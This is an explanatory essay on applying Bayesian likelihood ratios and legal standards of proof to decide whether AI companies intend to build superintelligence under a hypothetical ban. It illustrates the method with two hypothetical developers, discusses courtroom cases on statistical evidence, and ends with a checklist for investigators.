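The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of finding it if the company is aiming to build superintelligence, divided by the probability of finding it if the company isn't. A ratio above 1 supports the conclusion that the company has this aim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. The hypothetical email described earlier, which was 25 times as common in projects with the aim as in the rest, has a ratio of 25.

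The investigator also needs a starting probability. If one in five of the largest projects has the aim, she starts at 20%. She converts this to odds by dividing it by the probability that the company doesn't have the aim, which gives 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then lets her multiply:

final odds = starting odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio

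To turn odds back into a probability, she divides them by themselves plus one.

| Evidence | Ratio for A | A's odds | Ratio for B | B's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.25 | | 0.25 |
| Public superintelligence mission (A has one, B doesn't) | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Roadmap with a superhuman milestone (A has one, B doesn't) | 8 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Half of research computing spent on automating AI research | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.47 |
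| Final probability | | 90% | | 32% |

The ratio for the mission is low because companies also use grand language to recruit staff. It assumes one in four projects with the aim has such a mission, compared with one in six of the others. The roadmap's ratio of 8 assumes one in three projects with the aim has such a roadmap, compared with one in 24 of the others. Both companies behaved the same way, so the whole gap between 90% and 32% comes from what they wrote.

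A prosecutor could easily misuse the figure of one in 24 by telling the jury that A has only a one in 24 chance of being innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) calls this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose there are 120 large projects, and 24 have the aim. Eight of those 24 have such a roadmap, and so do four of the 96 without the aim, which is one in 24. Four of the 12 projects with the roadmap are therefore innocent, so the roadmap by itself leaves a one in three chance that A is innocent.

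The ratios for B treat its silence as weak evidence that it lacks the aim. If companies respond to a ban by writing less, a missing mission and a missing roadmap would not be evidence either way. Both ratios would then be 1, and B's probability would be 43%. Suppose the investigator also learns that B began training its staff to avoid the word "superintelligence" when the ban passed, and that such training is twice as common among companies with the aim as among those without it. B's probability then rises to 60%, enough for a civil case.

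### Evidence that comes from one source

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others among companies with the same aim. A jury in Los Angeles convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins of a 1964 robbery after a mathematician multiplied the probabilities of features witnesses described, including a beard (one in ten) and a moustache (one in four). He put the chance that a random couple would have all of them at one in 12 million. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because men with beards often have moustaches too.

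The evidence against A has the same problem. The same managers probably wrote the mission and the roadmap, and the staff may have moved chips to automating research because the roadmap called for it. If the roadmap fully explains the other two, only its likelihood ratio should count. A's odds are then 0.25 × 8 = 2, a probability of 67%. The right answer is probably between 67% and 90%.

Counting copies as new evidence makes this worse. If a board slide repeats the roadmap and the investigator multiplies the odds by 8 again, her probability that A intends to build superintelligence rises from 90% to almost 99%, although she has learned nothing new.

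### Where the 20% comes from

The result also depends on the starting probability, as the next table shows.

| Starting probability | A, all evidence | A, roadmap only | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% | 30% | 9% |
| 10% | 80% | 47% | 17% |
| 20% | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| 40% | 96% | 84% | 56% |

At a starting probability of about 35%, the probability of intent passes 95% for A and 50% for B. An investigator who came to think that a third of large projects were aiming at superintelligence would therefore become much more suspicious of B without learning anything new about it.

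Very strong evidence makes the starting probability less important. In *State v. Boyd* (1983), a Minnesota paternity case, an expert testified that about one in 1,121 unrelated men would match the child's genes as the defendant did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that the probability of paternity passes 90% for any starting probability above about 0.8%. The combined ratio for A is only 36, even if none of its evidence overlaps.

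The starting probability depends on which group is used to estimate it. Charles Shonubi was caught at a New York airport in 1991 with heroin in his stomach, and prosecutors estimated how much he had carried on earlier trips from the records of 117 other Nigerian smugglers. He was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. Few people would use toll collectors to estimate how much heroin he had smuggled, but the best choice of group is often less clear.

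A is a large project, and one in five large projects aims to build superintelligence. Among large projects with a superintelligence mission, as A has, the figure is 27%. The investigator may start from either number, but 27% already accounts for the mission, so multiplying the odds by 1.5 would count it twice.

### Both developers under each rule

Legal probabilists, who analyse proof in terms of probability, usually put the civil standard of proof at just over 50% and the criminal one at 90% or 95%. The table applies those standards to a ban that counts work towards superintelligence as development, except in the fourth row, which covers a ban on precursor characteristics.

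| What the ban requires | A, civil | A, criminal | B, civil | B, criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Liable | Uncertain, with 67% to 90% | Not liable, with 32% | Acquitted |
| Knowledge that superintelligence will result | Not liable | Acquitted | Not liable | Acquitted |
| Recklessness about that result | Probably liable | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably acquitted |
| Strict liability for a model with a banned trait | Liable if its model has the trait | The same, unless the court requires a guilty mind | Liable if its model has the trait | The same, unless the court requires a guilty mind |
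| Presumption of aim above 10^25 operations | Liable, because its roadmap defeats its rebuttal | Uncertain, because the prosecution must still prove the aim | Not liable if selling software is a permitted purpose | Acquitted |

A purpose requirement separates the two companies most clearly, but even under that requirement the criminal case against A is doubtful. An insider's testimony could settle the case. If an engineer testified that managers were really working towards the last milestone, and such testimony were five times as likely if A had the aim as if it did not, the probability that A had the aim would rise to between 91% and 98%.

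Neither developer would be liable under a knowledge requirement, since neither can be practically certain that its work will produce superintelligence. Both would probably be liable under a ban on precursor characteristics if their own tests had shown that their models could automate AI research.

The investigator can't reuse the 90% and 32% figures to judge recklessness, because they measure the chance that a company wants superintelligence, not the chance that it saw a risk. A's roadmap suggests that its managers thought superintelligence was possible. Whoever at B decided to use half of its research computing to automate research probably wondered where that might lead, but to prove it, the investigator would need something like a safety warning that B's managers had read.

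Whether the presumption applies depends heavily on the threshold legislators choose. Both programmes are above the limit in S. 5493 but below the 10^26 operations in S. 2938, the federal testing bill. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the 10^26 threshold as deliberately high. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. A presumption that used the higher threshold would not apply to either company.

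One way to choose a threshold is to compare the harms of the two mistakes. A court should act if the odds that the company is guilty exceed the harm of punishing an innocent company divided by the harm of letting a guilty one go. If the first mistake is nine times as bad, the odds must exceed 9, and A's are exactly 9.

Someone who thinks that missing a superintelligence project is three times as bad as stopping an innocent one should act against any developer whose odds of running such a project exceed one to three, and B's do. This rule would be dangerous in criminal trials, because the most frightening charges would become the easiest to prove. It is more reasonable for a short order to pause training while inspectors look at the logs, because a mistaken pause delays B by a few weeks.

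### If A would build only a safe superintelligence

Suppose A's roadmap adds that the company will build the final system only if it proves safe. The investigator shouldn't lower the 90%, because a company rarely attaches a condition to something it doesn't plan to do. The condition also hardly changes A's position under S. 5493, which would ban even a safe superintelligence.

Under a ban limited to unsafe superintelligence, the investigator must also ask whether A would really stop. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that A would go ahead if a rival were close. The probability that A has the forbidden purpose is then 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, and the civil case fails.

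Then she discovers that A once started a training run after failing its own safety review. If a company that would ignore its condition is four times as likely to do this as one that would honor it, the probability that A would ignore its condition rises from 40% to 73%. The overall probability is then about 65%, and the civil case succeeds again.

A's safety work could also count against it in a recklessness case, because it shows that its managers knew about the risk.

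### The argument over numerical proof

Lawyers have argued for more than fifty years about whether calculations like these belong in court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, legal probabilism remains a minority view among legal scholars.

The classic attack is *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) by Laurence Tribe, who had worked on the Collins case as a law clerk. He accepted that all proof involves probability and objected only to putting explicit numbers on it. The blog post *Laurence Tribe* (2012) quotes his complaint that jurors would have to estimate guilt at or near the start of the trial, before hearing the most important evidence. A juror who starts at 20% is hardly presuming that A is innocent, while one who starts at 1% comes closer to doing so but reaches only 27% after hearing all the evidence, which is too low even for a civil case.

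Tribe also feared that easily quantified evidence would lead jurors to neglect other evidence. A jury might give too much weight to the share of A's chips used to automate research, because it is a precise percentage, and too little to a witness who explains what the managers were trying to do.

Saks and Kidd (1980) replied in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication* that jurors who don't calculate fall back on intuition, which has biases of its own. The case of Sally Clark, an English mother whose two baby sons died, supports them, because it took better arithmetic to explain what was wrong with the figure her jury heard. A paediatrician told the jury that the chance of one cot death in a family like hers was one in 8,543. He multiplied the figure by itself to get one in 73 million for two, and the jury convicted her of murder. He had assumed that the deaths were independent, but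 a family may have a genetic tendency to cot death. He also hadn't compared his figure with the chance of a mother murdering two babies, which is tiny too. An appeal court later quashed the conviction.

A harder objection is that a high probability sometimes doesn't seem to be enough. The legal scholar Charles Nesson imagined 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 of whom kill a guard while one takes no part. If prosecutors charge one of them at random, he is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people think a jury shouldn't convict him on that figure alone. In experiments by the psychologist Gary Wells, mock jurors were also reluctant to find against a bus company just because it owned most of the buses in town.

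This objection affects B more than A, because A's roadmap is evidence about A in particular, while the only evidence against B is conduct it shares with many other companies. That conduct alone would raise the probability that B intended to build superintelligence from 40% to 67%. Every company that behaved the same way would then lose its civil case, including the third that were innocent.

Probabilities are also harder to apply when a case has several elements. Suppose a regulator must show that A had the aim, which is 90% likely, and that A had a realistic chance of success, which is 55% likely. Each meets the civil standard, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is just under 50%. Courts generally ask whether the regulator has proved each element, so A would lose even though it is slightly more likely than not that at least one element is false.

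Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American evidence scholars, think jurors should ask which side's story better explains the evidence. B's story, that it wants cheaper research and better products, explains everything the investigator found. A has to argue that its managers wrote a superintelligence roadmap for show and then happened to use their chips as it prescribed, which is a worse explanation than that they meant what they wrote. This test gives the same results as the civil calculation without numbers, but it is harder to say how much better the prosecution's story must be in a criminal trial.

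English judges have sided with the sceptics. In *R v Adams* (1996), a rape case, a defence expert took jurors through Bayes' theorem step by step. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial and said the method plunged juries into needless complexity.

The biggest problem under a superintelligence ban would be the lack of data. A DNA analyst can count how often a genetic profile occurs, but nobody has a list of companies known to have aimed at superintelligence, so the ratio of 8 for a roadmap is a guess. A ratio of 3 would make A's probability 77%, and a ratio of 20 would make it 96%. A prosecutor shouldn't present such a figure to a jury as a measurement. The arithmetic is more useful to the investigator, who can use it to see which assumptions the case depends on and what to look for next.

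### A checklist for the investigator

1. Identify the mental state that the ban requires, and list the facts that would prove it.
2. Choose a starting probability before reading the documents, note which group it comes from, and repeat the calculation with half and double that figure.
3. For each piece of evidence, estimate how often an ordinary commercial company would produce it.
4. Find out who wrote each document and what they copied it from, and count copies once.
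5. Check whether money, chips or staff moved after the company adopted the plan.
6. Keep a record of what the search failed to find, and whether the company would normally have had it.
7. Ask the company for its innocent explanation and test it against the chip logs.
8. Interview people who worked on the project, including those who have left.

A case is probably weak if any of these is true.

- It rests mainly on the size of the training run or on the word "superintelligence".
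- It depends on one document. Without the roadmap, A's probability falls from 90% to 53%, even if the mission and the conduct are independent.
- A modest change in the starting probability reverses the result.
- The company's commercial explanation accounts for the evidence equally well.
- Nobody can name a person at the company who had the aim.
- The main evidence is that the company wrote nothing down.
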